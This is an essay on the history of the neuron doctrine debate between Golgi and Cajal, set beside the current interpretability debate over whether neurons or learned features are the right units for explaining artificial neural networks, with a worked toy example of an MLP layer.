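# The neuron doctrine debate and the choice of units in neural network interpretability

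## What counts as a unit in a brain and in an artificial network

The neuron doctrine is the view that the nervous system consists of separate nerve cells, each of them a unit of structure, development and function. Its rival in the late nineteenth century was reticular theory, the view that nerve cells or their fibres form one connected network that works as a whole. The anatomist Camillo Golgi led the supporters of reticular theory, and Santiago Ramón y Cajal led those of the neuron doctrine. Both men used a stain that Golgi had invented, and they still disagreed when they shared the Nobel Prize in 1906. Electron microscopy settled the main anatomical question in Cajal's favour in the 1950s.

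Researchers who try to explain artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, now have a similar dispute. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, divides a trained network into parts and works out what each part does. They disagree about the unit of analysis, which is the kind of part one divides a system into in order to describe, explain or change it. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, called the neuron the network's most natural computational unit but found it a poor unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to parts learned by a second network. Some researchers have since returned to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description in terms of neurons can be as compact as one in terms of learned parts. In October 2026 Cammarata,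 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, went further and argued that the network's own neurons had been legible building blocks all along. By late November inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, had replied with measurements from 23 models, in which larger models generally need more neurons for each piece of text.

In both disputes, the two sides divide the same material differently. Whether a division is right depends a good deal on what a "unit" is supposed to be, and people have used the word in several senses at once.

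### The nerve cell and the cell theory

A typical nerve cell has a cell body, which holds the nucleus, and two kinds of extension. Dendrites branch out from the body and carry signals towards it. The axon is a single long fibre that carries signals away from the body to the axon's terminals. There the signal passes to the next cell, usually through a chemical that the terminal releases into a narrow gap between the cells. Some human axons run for about a metre, from the base of the spine to the foot, and are far thinner than a hair.

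Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann proposed in 1838 and 1839 that all plants and animals consist of cells. The theory was hard to apply to nerve tissue, partly because researchers used the word "cell" differently. According to *Motor Endplate*, a history of the junction between nerve and muscle, some meant the nucleus, while others meant the cell body or some further structure. The bigger problem was that nobody had seen a whole nerve cell. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* describes how researchers identified its parts over almost 150 years. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw "fine vessels" inside a nerve about 300 years ago, and Felice Fontana clearly identified them as fibres more than sixty years later. In the 1830s Christian Ehrenberg described globules in the nervous tissue of leeches, which he took for nuclei from blood cells. A few years later Gabriel Valentin drew the cell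 body with its nucleus but still thought it was separate from the fibre. Robert Remak saw in the same year that the two were continuous. Otto Deiters identified the last part, the dendrites, in the 1860s, after chemists had provided better ways to harden and colour tissue.

Supporters of a continuous nerve network had a precedent in cell theory, because microscopists had recognised that a muscle fibre is a single mass with many nuclei. *The discovery of the growth cone and its influence* links that finding to the belief that nerve cells were also continuous. In 1871 and 1872 the German anatomist Joseph von Gerlach proposed that the finest branches of the dendrites formed such a network, which was reasonable given what microscopes could then show. His was the leading theory when Golgi introduced his stain, according to *The Original Histological Slides of Camillo Golgi and His Discoveries*.

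### The artificial neuron and the parts around it

An artificial neuron is one number that a network computes from other numbers. The network multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products, adds a constant *b* (the bias), and puts the total through a fixed non-linear function *f*:

*a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)*

Training sets the weights and the bias, and engineers choose *f*. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result *a* is the artificial neuron's activation, and a layer's activations, listed in order, form its activation vector. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) explains, however, that in networks that process images, "neuron" often means a filter that slides across the picture and produces a map of values instead of a single one.

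Most of the current argument concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers sit between the attention layers. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), like most work in the field, uses "neurons" to mean the hidden values of an MLP layer. Many recent models replace ReLU with a smoother function and multiply its output by a second weighted sum. An activation can then be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so some researchers count the two signs, or "poles", of a neuron separately.

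In a toy model, the residual stream holds three numbers. The first is 1 if the text is French and 0 if it is English. The second is 1 if the last sentence is a question and 0 if it is a statement. The third starts at 0, and the model's final step turns a high value there into a high probability for the word "oui". An MLP layer with two artificial neurons takes these numbers as input. Neuron A has weights 1, 1 and 0 and a bias of −1; neuron B has weights 1, −1 and 0 and no bias.

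| Text | First two stream numbers | Totals for A and B | Activations after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French question | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| French statement | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| English question | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| English statement | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Neuron A is active only on French questions, and neuron B on French statements. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. If that vector is (0, 0, 1) for A and (0, 0, −1) for B, then A makes "oui" more likely and B makes it less likely.

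A direction is a weighted combination of the numbers in a vector. "French" has the direction (1, 0, 0) in this stream and "question" has (0, 1, 0), and the stream for a French question is the sum of the two. The chain from those two directions through neuron A to the third number and on to "oui" is a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers usually check a circuit by ablation, which means switching a part off or replacing its value. When A is set to zero, a French question no longer raises the probability of "oui".

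"French" and "question" are features, a term that researchers use loosely. Most use it for a property of the input that a network seems to represent, usually as a direction. The designer of the toy model chose its features, but researchers have to infer those of a trained network, so they need some idea of what would count as one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a network has learned that people have not. The third, which they tentatively preferred, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It is a little odd that this definition relies on neurons, since the paper did much to move the field away from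 them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah preferred to define features as whatever independent units a representation breaks down into, and admitted that this is fuzzy.

### Why some axes are special

Nothing so far explains why we should describe the MLP layer by A and B in particular. Their values define a point on a plane, and we can choose any pair of axes for that plane. For example, we could use the sum S = A + B and the difference D = A − B instead. This loses no information, because we can recover A and B from S and D.

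ReLU distinguishes the two descriptions, because changing the axes on which it acts changes what this network computes. For an English question, the totals for A and B are 0 and −1, and ReLU turns both into 0. In the new description, the same totals are S = −1 and D = 1. Applying ReLU to those instead gives S = 0 and D = 1, which translates back into A = 0.5 and B = −0.5. Multiplying these values by the vectors that A and B write to the stream raises the third number by 1, so the toy model would promote "oui" as strongly after an English question as after a French one.

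Elhage, Hume and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis, and they generally use the word "neuron" only for these axes. The neuron basis describes a layer in terms of its individual neurons. Olah compares a privileged basis to a processor whose instructions act on bytes, which makes it useful to keep one thing in each byte. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Features can't each have their own neuron if a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

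The residual stream has no such built-in axes. Layers read from it and write to it through weighted sums, which work equally well in any coordinates. If we replace the first two stream numbers in the toy model with their sum and their difference, the direction for "French" becomes (1, 1, 0) and the direction for "question" becomes (1, −1, 0). If we then change A's weights to 1, 0, 0 and B's to 0, 1, 0, every activation in the table stays the same, although no single stream number stands for "French" any more. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that, in an idealised class of networks, two networks can match exactly, up to a change of coordinates in the stream, without having a single stream coordinate in common.

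Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the effect of rotating the residual stream in a language model with 200 million parameters. They first replaced the model's normalisation step, which depends slightly on the choice of axes, with one that does not. They then applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The model's prediction error, about 3.02 on their scale, changed by less than it does between training runs with different random starts.

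So the design of a transformer does not favour any stream coordinate, but training does. In the same study, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. If features lay in random directions, each would spread over all the coordinates, and the values would follow a bell curve. The actual values had much heavier tails, which disappeared when the researchers rotated the vectors. They mainly suspect that Adam, the standard training algorithm, causes this because it rescales the update for each stored weight separately, but they did not prove it.

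In the newest test, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared one small language model with others. They matched each coordinate of one model to the coordinate of the other that correlated with it best, then checked the matches on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small but had the same sign in all twelve pairs of models, and similar gaps appeared when they matched coordinates to human brain scans and to linguistic properties. A rotation chosen for the best possible match did considerably better than the models' own axes. Stream coordinates are therefore not arbitrary, but they make a poor list of the network's parts.

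### Four senses of "unit"

People who ask whether the neuron is "the" unit may mean a physical part, a product of development or training, a part with its own causal role, or a part with one describable meaning. A part can fit one of these descriptions but not another, and this happens more often than one might expect.

A nerve cell is a physical part with a boundary, its membrane, although Golgi and Cajal disagreed about whether neighbouring cells were continuous with one another. An artificial neuron is a row of weights in a matrix and has no such boundary. Calling it "physical" is a stretch, but the network's specification defines it and anyone can read its value directly. Directions that do not line up with neurons are harder to identify. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a researcher needs an additional tool to find one, such as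 a classifier or a second network, and can then reasonably wonder how much of the result came from the tool.

Another way to identify a unit is by how it develops. The Swiss anatomist Wilhelm His saw that growing axons in the developing nervous system were continuous with young nerve cells, which is evidence that cell and fibre have one origin. Something with a single boundary can still have many origins. A muscle fibre, for example, has one membrane but forms when many cells fuse. Artificial neurons do not develop as biological ones do, because engineers fix their number before training begins and training only sets their weights. Training does produce features and circuits, and one can ask whether they appear again in a second network trained from a different random start. De Varda and colleagues distinguish this question, whether the same axes recur across systems, from whether an axis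 lines up with anything interpretable.

A part has a causal role if changing it changes something else. Mueller and colleagues measure this by what they call the indirect effect. They run the network normally, run it again with the part set to some other value, and subtract the second output from the first. For neuron A in the toy model, with the third stream number as the output and zero as the replacement value, the indirect effect is 1 on a French question and 0 on every other text. A causal role is always relative to some inputs and some output. A group of parts can also have a causal role, but a layer of *n* neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups, far too many to test one by one in a real model. The anatomists faced a similar problem. After the work of Remak and Deiters, they knew that the fibre and the cell body were one physical unit, but most of them thought that nerve signals ran straight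 along the fibre and that the body only nourished it.

Units can also be identified by meaning. Neuron A has one short description, "French question". If it also responded to chess notation, it would still be one row of weights with one output vector, but it would be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. How many things a neuron responds to depends partly on who is counting, so Tigges and colleagues first study what a neuron does in its circuits and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. It is also common for something to have a clear meaning but no causal role. After the MLP layer has run, a classifier trained on the first number in the toy model's stream could still separate French from English perfectly, but that number no longer affects the output because the final step uses only the third number.

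The German anatomist Wilhelm Waldeyer combined several of these senses when he formulated the neuron theory in 1891. *Wilhelm von Waldeyer-Hartz*, a survey of his work, summarises his nerve cell as a genetic, anatomical, functional and trophic (nourishing) unit. Interpretability researchers agree on where an artificial neuron begins and ends. They argue about causal role, and also about meaning, which Waldeyer did not include.

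## 1873 to 1891: one stain read as a network and as separate cells

In 1873 Camillo Golgi was chief physician at a hospital for the chronically ill near Milan and did his research in a makeshift laboratory in his kitchen. That February he wrote to a friend that he had found a reaction that would show the structure of the cerebral cortex "even to the blind". He published it in August and called it the black reaction. Anatomists could now see a nerve cell with all its dendrites and at least the start of its axon, but they still disagreed about whether such cells were separate.

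### How the black reaction works

To stain brain tissue, Golgi first hardened blocks of it in a 2–2.5% solution of potassium dichromate for one day to fifty or more, then moved them into a weak solution of silver nitrate. The two salts react to form silver chromate, a dark solid that fills some of the cells. When he sliced the block, he saw black cells on a pale yellow background. According to *The Original Histological Slides of Camillo Golgi and His Discoveries*, he had used both chemicals before. The new step was to use silver nitrate where other anatomists used a dye.

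A dye such as carmine binds to particular substances, so it colours every cell that contains them. It shows a crowd of cell bodies with the stumps of their fibres, but not the finest branches. Silver chromate instead grows through the inside of a cell. *Dynamics of Golgi impregnation in neurons* (1992) reports time-lapse recordings of the reaction in slices of cortex. Crystals either entered a cell where the slice had cut its membrane or started from scattered points in the tissue. The deposit then spread inside the cell until the cell was full. Under the electron microscope, it did not cross membranes. Because the deposit fills the cell, even the thinnest branches are visible and attached.

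Golgi's stain leaves most nerve cells empty. Bock, in *Cajal, Golgi, Nansen, Schäfer and the Neuron Doctrine*, puts the stained share at 1–5%. The best measurement comes from *On the "selectivity" of the Golgi-Cox method* (1975), a study of a later variant of the stain in one small area of mouse cortex. The researchers coloured the remaining cells with a second stain and counted both kinds in ten hemispheres. On average, the Golgi-Cox stain had filled 1.29% of the nerve cells, with a range of 0.73% to 2.26%. The filled cells resembled the others in size and position, so the selection seems to be random.

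Nobody has explained why the stain fills one cell and not its neighbour. Chemists know more about what the reaction needs to work anywhere in the block. *The acidophilic nature of neuronal Golgi impregnation* reports that in rat brain the reaction filled cells evenly in a slightly acidic solution but only partly in a neutral one. Phosphate could replace dichromate, but chloride and nitrate produced no staining.

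The low share of stained cells was lucky, because an anatomist needs a thick slice to follow a long fibre (two of Golgi's surviving slices are between 150 and 200 micrometres thick), and a thick slice in which every cell was black would be useless. But if about 99 cells in 100 are invisible, someone who follows a fibre to its tip usually can't see the cell it touches there.

### Golgi's network of axons

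In Gerlach's scheme, some axons came straight from a cell body and others arose from the net of joined dendrites (DeFelipe 2025, *Cajal and the discovery of the Golgi method*). Golgi rejected this scheme after using the new stain. He followed dendrites to their tips and found that they ended freely, many of them next to blood vessels, which led him to think that they fed the cell. He also found that a nerve cell has a single axon, which always starts at the cell body and has side branches. Earlier anatomists had thought that the axon did not branch.

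Golgi sorted nerve cells into two types by how their axons branch. The axon of a type I cell gives off side branches but remains a recognisable fibre and usually continues into the white matter or a nerve root. The axon of a type II cell divides repeatedly until it can no longer be distinguished from the fibres around it. Golgi cautiously suggested that type I cells were motor and type II cells sensory. In the spinal cord he could trace motor fibres back to the axons of individual cells, but incoming sensory fibres divided until he lost them. Cajal objected that some cells of the retina are plainly sensory and have long axons. He kept the anatomical distinction, which anatomists still use, but rejected the functions Golgi had assigned to the two types.

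Golgi centred his theory on the place where he could no longer trace these fibres. He called it the diffuse nerve network and regarded it as an organ in its own right. In his Nobel lecture, *The neuron doctrine* (1906), Golgi listed its components: side branches of type I axons, the entire axons of type II cells, side branches of fibres on their way to type I cells, and many other fibres that divide until they lose their individuality. In his account, every nerve cell in the brain and spinal cord contributed to it.

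Golgi saw what he took for closed meshes in the spinal cord, but he recalled having said at the time that nobody needed to assume fusion to explain how groups of cells affect each other. The fibres in the network had no insulating sheath, ran side by side and touched often, and he thought such contacts were more than enough to pass an impulse on in any direction. His description is looser than the usual textbook account, which says he believed that axons fuse with one another. Bock, for example, writes that reticularists like Golgi insisted on a physical join.

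Golgi gave this account many years later, and it is not entirely consistent, since he went on to say that the network proved "the anatomical and functional continuity between nerve cells". *From images to physiology* (Mazzarello, 2018) describes the axons in Golgi's theory as "fused (or intimately interlaced)". It seems Golgi believed in some fusion but could have accepted a theory without it, as long as the theory kept the idea that nerve cells act together in groups.

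Golgi's favourite example was the dentate gyrus, a strip of small cells in the hippocampus. Each cell sends out one thin axon, which soon splits into fine filaments. A bundle of fibres arriving from the other side also splits, and the two sets of filaments interlace in a layer between them. Golgi reasoned that because the fibres and cells all share this layer, no incoming fibre has a separate path to any one cell, so the whole gyrus must act as a group. This argument works only if impulses can pass wherever two filaments touch. If they pass at only some contacts, the same tangle could contain any number of separate paths between individual fibres and cells.

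Golgi argued in much the same way against sharp localisation, the view that each function has its own clearly bounded area of the brain. A single fibre may branch to reach a huge number of cells, some in centres far apart. He accepted that most fibres of a given kind go to a certain territory, but thought that territories merged gradually into one another. He also pointed to experiments in which the borders of such areas were imprecise and other areas could compensate for a loss. He thought that the specific character of a sensation or movement comes from the organ at the far end of the nerve and depends little on the internal organisation of the brain's centres.

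### The evidence for separate cells

The earliest evidence that nerve cells are separate came from jellyfish. In August 1877 Edward Schäfer, a physiologist at University College London, looked for nerves in *Aurelia aurita*. He stained the tissue with gold chloride, traced individual fibres, and reported that none was continuous with any other.

The Royal Society's referees disagreed about Schäfer's paper. *Referee's report by Edwin Ray Lankester* called its conclusions "too dubious" for the society's main journal. *Referee's report by Allen Thomson* saw no reason to doubt them, and the society published the paper in 1878. Horridge's *An Action Potential from the Motor Nerves of the Jellyfish Aurellia aurita* later confirmed Schäfer's account with a silver stain. The cells form a network, but they are separate, and their fibres often run close together. Finding a network therefore did not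 prove that its cells were continuous.

The embryologist Wilhelm His reported in October 1886 that the nervous system of a young human embryo is a mass of independent cells. He concluded that a nerve fibre does not have to be continuous with a part of the body in order to affect it. Golgi objected that cells that begin separately could join later, and that a failure to see connections may only mean that the method is too weak. To support the second objection, he cited a layer of the skin whose cells had seemed independent until better stains showed fibrils running between them. The first objection is sound as far as it goes, because evidence from embryos alone cannot settle what adult tissue is like.

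August Forel, a psychiatrist in Zurich, had evidence that did not depend on seeing the finest branches. He cut bundles of nerve fibres and observed which parts of the brain degenerated. In January 1887 he reported that the damage was sharply limited to the cells whose fibres he had cut. He concluded that nerve cells are in contact but not continuous. Golgi answered that degeneration reflects a general effect on larger territories, which does little to explain the sharp limit. A better reply would have been that two cells could be joined by a thin bridge without needing each other to survive.

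Fridtjof Nansen, who later became famous as a polar explorer, was a curator at the museum in Bergen when he travelled to Pavia in April 1886 to learn the black reaction. He used it on simple sea animals. In his 1887 monograph, which Bock quotes, he argued that if nerve cells usually communicated through direct joins, such joins should be common. He had examined a great many slides without finding a join that was beyond doubt, so he concluded that, as a rule, they do not exist.

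The strength of this evidence depends on whether the stain would have shown a join between cells, which nobody could know in 1887. Time-lapse recordings from 1992 support Nansen. If the deposit spreads through the inside of a cell until a membrane stops it, it should have run through an open join into the next cell.

Nansen was not entirely on Cajal's side, though. *On Fridtjof Nansen's contribution to neuroscience* (2021), a note from the Federation of European Neuroscience Societies (FENS), credits him with both the neuron doctrine and the insight that cells communicate in the "dotted substance" between their bodies. The dotted substance is the same fine tangle that Golgi saw as an organ. Golgi even cited Nansen as someone who had thought that nervous activity takes place in the tangle rather than in the cell bodies, a view one could hold while rejecting fusion.

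### Cajal's changes to the method

Cajal first saw good examples of the black reaction in Madrid, at the house of the psychiatrist Luis Simarro. He dated the visit to 1887, although one of his slides is dated 1886. He then changed the staining procedure.

The first was to stain the tissue twice. After the usual treatment, he put the block back into a mixture of dichromate and osmic acid for a day or two, and then back into silver for 24 hours. Silver chromate could then form again, and the results were better.

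Cajal also chose embryos and small, young animals. In adults, many axons have a myelin sheath that hinders the silver from getting in, so the stain can stop before the fibre does. Young tissue has less myelin, so Cajal could follow axons much further. His slices were also thinner, at around 100 micrometres, which made it easier to keep track of one fibre among others at different depths. Golgi had used some newborn and even fetal animals for his work on the spinal cord, so their material differed in degree.

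These details mattered because the dispute had moved to the ends of axons. When the stain gives out partway along a fibre, the fibre can appear either to end freely or to become too thin to see. Golgi tended to read it the second way. In the caption to one plate of cells from the cortex, he explained that the axon had grown too thin to follow any further and was "destined to get lost in the diffuse net". He inferred the connection to the net because he could not see it at that point.

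Cajal published his first major results in 1888, in a paper on the cerebellum of birds. He agreed with Golgi that dendrites end freely and added that axons do too. His best evidence was where the axons ended. In the outer layer of the cerebellum, small cells send out axons whose branches form baskets around the bodies of the large Purkinje cells. Other fibres climb along the Purkinje cells' dendrites. In his Nobel lecture, which *Circuits and Synapses* (2021) quotes at length, Cajal stressed that axon branches always make contact with a cell body or with dendrites, and never only with other axon branches. If these endings were just places where the stain had failed, we would expect them to be scattered, not to form baskets around one kind of cell.

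Few people had noticed any of this by October 1889, when Cajal took his slides to a meeting of the German Anatomical Society in Berlin. The Belgian anatomist Arthur van Gehuchten, who attended, remembered people smiling in disbelief. Cajal showed his preparations under the microscope to Albert von Kölliker, the most influential histologist in Germany. Kölliker had supported the nerve network theory himself, but within months he confirmed what Cajal had described and told others about it.

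### Waldeyer's neuron and the claims it joined

In six articles published in a German medical weekly between 29 October and 10 December 1891, Waldeyer reviewed the recent work and named the unit the neuron. He did none of the experiments himself. Cajal complained that Waldeyer had only popularised his work and invented a word.

Waldeyer's neuron consists of the nerve cell, its fibre and the fibre's terminal branches. He called neurons "anatomically and genetically independent of each other", where "genetically" refers to their origin in the embryo. Golgi pointed out that this definition does not mention function. Waldeyer discussed function at the end of his review, and other researchers soon made the idea more precise. By Golgi's count, the doctrine then combined at least six claims, and the support for them varied widely in quality.

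| Claim | Main support by 1891 | Golgi's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron comes from one embryonic cell | His's work on embryos | Cells that start separately may join later |
| The adult cell, with all its fibres, is one separate cell | Stained cells without any certain joins | Every cell contributes to the diffuse network |
| Each neuron is a unit of function | An inference from anatomy | Cells act in groups |
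| Neurons communicate only by contact | Cajal's baskets and climbing fibres | The fibres pass the Purkinje cells and enter the network |
| There is hardly any nervous tissue apart from neurons | The same stained cells | The network is a distinct organ |
| A neuron is a unit of nourishment | Forel's experiments | Degeneration reflects effects on larger territories |

The third entry, that each nerve cell works as a unit, is the weakest. Nobody in 1891 could record the activity of a single nerve cell, so the claim rested on how the cells looked. But a cell can be separate from its neighbours and still do nothing useful except together with them. In *Relating the neuron doctrine to the cell theory*, Guillery (2007) argues that the doctrine goes beyond the cell theory applied to nerves, as people often describe it, and that many of its additional claims no longer hold. He would keep it as a practical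 tool, especially for working out the long pathways of the brain.

### Dynamic polarisation

Cajal also wanted to know which way signals travel. Most anatomists at the time thought that axons carry impulses away from the cell body and that dendrites provide nourishment. By 1889 Cajal had recognised that at least some dendrites receive signals, and in 1891 he generalised this into the law of dynamic polarisation, under which signals always run from the dendrites and cell body to the axon.

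Cajal inferred this from places where the direction of the signal is obvious. Light strikes the back of the eye, so signals in the retina must start at the light-sensitive cells and travel towards the brain. They pass through two further kinds of cell, and at each step he found dendrites on the side where the signal arrives and an axon on the side where it leaves. The sense of smell has the same arrangement. He then assumed that dendrites and axons do the same jobs in parts of the brain where nobody knew the direction.

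This made anatomy far more useful, because anyone who could tell a dendrite from an axon could now mark the direction of signals on a drawing of stained cells. It also made the drawings depend on the rule. The anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó published a diagram of hippocampal circuits in 1934 and warned that the diagram would mean something quite different if contacts between cells were not one-way.

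Sensory cells beside the spinal cord were hard to reconcile with the rule that a process carrying signals towards the cell body is a dendrite. Each has a single process that splits into a T, with one branch going out to the body and the other into the spinal cord. The outer branch carries signals towards the cell body, so the rule makes it a dendrite, although it is long and has a myelin sheath like an axon. Cajal accepted this and attributed the sheath to the fibre's length. He later allowed that signals might pass directly from one branch to the other, bypassing the cell body. Golgi rejected both ideas, the second because he saw the fibres bend towards the cell body instead of running straight across.

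Golgi said that dynamic polarisation was not an essential part of the neuron theory, but one interpretation of how nerves function, which did not exclude others. He was right that the theory does not logically require it, since cells can be separate whether signals run through them one way or both ways. The passage from Waldeyer that Golgi quoted also allows sensory impulses to travel in either direction.

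Golgi may not have objected to the direction of the signal. His drawings of nerve cells in an 1883 treatise have arrows pointing from the dendrites to the axon, and *The Original Histological Slides of Camillo Golgi and His Discoveries* takes this to mean that he understood the signal's path eight years before Cajal's law. That is a little hard to reconcile with his belief that dendrites feed the cell, but he did allow that they might also carry signals.

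### What the two men saw and what they expected

By the 1890s Golgi and Cajal agreed that dendrites end freely, that axons branch, and that an impulse can pass between fibres that merely touch. DeFelipe thinks Cajal went further mainly because he was better at noticing and interpreting small details, since anatomists of the time had similar microscopes and methods. That explanation gives too little weight to Cajal's changes to the method. Some of the disagreement probably came from the slides, because a thick slice of adult brain contains more fibres that fade out or cross at different depths.

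Cajal and Golgi also differed in how far they trusted the stain. Cajal described tiny spines on the dendrites of Purkinje cells, which he at first took for stray specks of silver. He changed his mind because they appeared every time, even where the staining was otherwise delicate. Golgi left them out of his early descriptions, although they are visible in his surviving slides. He had seen similar bumps on other cells and on axons, and he may have dismissed them as flaws in the stain. He was too cautious, and his belief in a network played no obvious part in the omission.

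The baskets are harder to explain this way. Both men looked at the same fibres beside the same Purkinje cells. Cajal saw them end there, while Golgi saw them pass by and break up into the network in the layer below. Mazzarello considers the whole controversy a case of "theory-driven perception", in which Golgi looked with a holistic idea of the brain and Cajal with the idea of independent units. The gap between two nerve cells is about 10 to 20 nanometres wide, far too small for any microscope of the day, so Cajal was inferring a separation he could not see. He had better grounds than Golgi, though, because he had followed more axons to their ends.

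Golgi's own drawings are the clearest sign that expectation affected what he recorded. *The diffuse nervous network of Camillo Golgi* (Mazzarello, 2011) compares the drawings he published between 1873 and 1885 with those in his 1906 lecture. The early drawings show the branching axons of the cerebellum and the olfactory bulb as separate from one another, while the later ones show a continuous network filling an entire layer of the cerebellum. Golgi had adjusted his staining recipe in the meantime, so new slides may account for part of the change, but he also drew the continuous network for a lecture against the neuron theory.

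## 1891 to 1959: why the dispute lasted and what settled it

Network theories returned within a few years of Waldeyer's review, with new evidence. In the 1890s anatomists developed stains for neurofibrils, fine threads inside nerve cells and their fibres. Some who traced the threads under the microscope thought they ran from one cell into the next. Opponents attributed this apparent continuity to the stains, and until the 1950s no instrument could show who was right.

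### Neurofibrils as a rival unit

The Hungarian zoologist István Apáthy described the threads in 1897 in a study of some 250 pages. A reviewer took it for a theory of how nerves develop and how nervous energy circulates. Apáthy replied in *Bemerkungen zu Garbowski's Darstellung meiner Lehre von den leitenden Nervenelementen* that he could not recognise his own work in this account, and that his subject was the "conducting element" of the nervous system and its position relative to the cells. Others soon joined him, and Schröder's 1899 review of this literature lists two 1898 papers by the German physiologist Albrecht Bethe, one on the shore crab and one on humans and other vertebrates.

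Cajal summarised Apáthy and Bethe's theory of nerve conduction in an article of July 1907, which Partsalis, Blazquez and Triarhou translated in *The Renaissance of the Neuron Doctrine* (2013). In this theory, the neurofibrils, which are threads inside the nerve cell, did all the conducting, and the substance around them only nourished the cell. Each neurofibril was an insulated conductor that ran through the cell without branching or joining its neighbours, and the cell body was merely a place where many of them crossed. The unit of the nervous system would then be the neurofibril, and the neuron doctrine would be wrong about the size of the unit as well as about the boundary between cells.

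Cajal's own stain for neurofibrils, the reduced silver method, showed thin cross-links between the thick threads. He concluded that the threads form one continuous mesh inside each cell, and that they had looked independent to Bethe only because Bethe's stain missed the thin ones. He also found that the threads form loops where a motor nerve ends in a muscle. If they were the only conductors, he argued, a signal would go round the loop and back to its own cell without reaching the muscle. The mesh also changed too much to be a set of fixed wires. Cajal reported in his Nobel lecture, *The structure and connexions of neurons* (1906), that the threads bunched into thick cords in hibernating lizards and changed in a young rabbit after six hours at 10 °C.

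The argument from loops rested on the untested assumption that a signal cannot leave a thread sideways. Its conclusion was still right, because neurofibrils are part of the cell's internal skeleton and nerve impulses travel along the cell's membrane.

Both sides often explained the other's structures as products of the stain or as misread tissue:

| Structure | Who relied on it | How critics explained it |
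|---|---|---|
| Separate threads running through a cell | Apáthy and Bethe | The stain missed the cross-links (Cajal) |
| A mesh of threads inside the cell | Donaggio and Cajal | Threads had clumped together, or clotted cell fluid had taken up the stain (Jäderholm) |
| A net on the cell's surface | Bethe | It is a sheath and not nervous tissue (Golgi and Cajal) |
| Axon endings fused with the next cell | Held | The images are accidental (Cajal) |
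| Spines on dendrites | Cajal | They are silver crystals (Kölliker) |

Golgi and Cajal were on the same side about the net on the cell's surface. Golgi had described it as a covering of uncertain nature, and he complained that people had named it after him and confused it with his diffuse network. Bethe thought that it joined the axon endings outside a cell to the threads inside. Bethe let Cajal examine his original slides, and Cajal found that the stain had not coloured the axon endings. The net lay on top of the threads, and he could see no connection between them.

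Two other critics of the neuron doctrine held quite different views from Bethe. The neuropathologist Franz Nissl invented a standard stain for nerve cells but did not accept the neuron theory, according to Gomes (2019), in *Franz Nissl (1860-1919), noted neuropsychiatrist and neuropathologist*. He thought the grey matter contained a further nervous substance between the cells. Golgi objected that Nissl could define it only as whatever lay between the cells and the ends of the myelinated fibres. According to *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, the anatomist Hans Held identified a large axon ending in the hearing pathway, now known as the calyx synapse. He nevertheless believed that such endings fused with the cells they touched. Cajal counted six or eight network theories that contradicted one another. The contradictions weakened the case for any one theory, but they also meant that refuting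 Bethe's theory did not refute Held's.

### The Nobel lectures of 1906

Golgi and Cajal met for the first time in Stockholm on 6 December 1906, and Golgi lectured five days later. He began by saying that the neuron doctrine was generally recognised to be "going out of favour", then admitted that most physiologists, anatomists and pathologists still supported it.

Golgi had some basis for the remark. Cajal conceded in 1907 that until 1903 most work on how nerve fibres grow and regenerate had followed a theory hostile to the doctrine. He was replying to Eduardo García Solá, rector of the University of Granada, who had just announced the "decadence of the neuron". But Cajal thought opinion had turned back towards the doctrine over the previous three years. If he was right, Golgi's remark was out of date, though not invented.

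Golgi then took the doctrine's claims one at a time. He began with the claim that each neuron comes from a single embryonic cell. Wilhelm His had based it mainly on human embryos and ordinary stains, whereas the black reaction showed surprisingly complex structures in chick embryos only four days old. Golgi used this to support his objection that a weak method may miss connections, though one can say the same about any two things that look separate. He made a better point about regeneration. Work in his own laboratory had shown that new fibres in a cut nerve always grow from existing fibres, but he correctly noted that this does not prove that each fibre belongs to one cell. He also rejected papers claiming that a nerve cell forms from several cells, although they would have helped his case.

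Golgi decided that the research on threads in adult nerve cells counted neither for nor against the neuron doctrine. He said that threads passing from cell to cell, as Apáthy described, ought to destroy the doctrine. But Apáthy had worked on invertebrates, particularly worms, and Golgi saw no grounds for applying the result to vertebrates. For vertebrates, he considered the work of Bethe and of the Italian Arturo Donaggio, who disagreed about whether the threads merely pass through a cell or form a mesh around its nucleus.

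That was sensible, but it left the diffuse network as his main evidence against separate adult cells. He was less cautious about the network, insisting that it was an anatomical fact and not a hypothesis.

Golgi's best objections concerned function. He said that nobody could test the law of dynamic polarisation directly, which was still true in 1906, so he could reasonably suggest that cells might work only in groups. But he also concluded that none of Waldeyer's arguments would withstand examination, when he had shown only that several were inconclusive.

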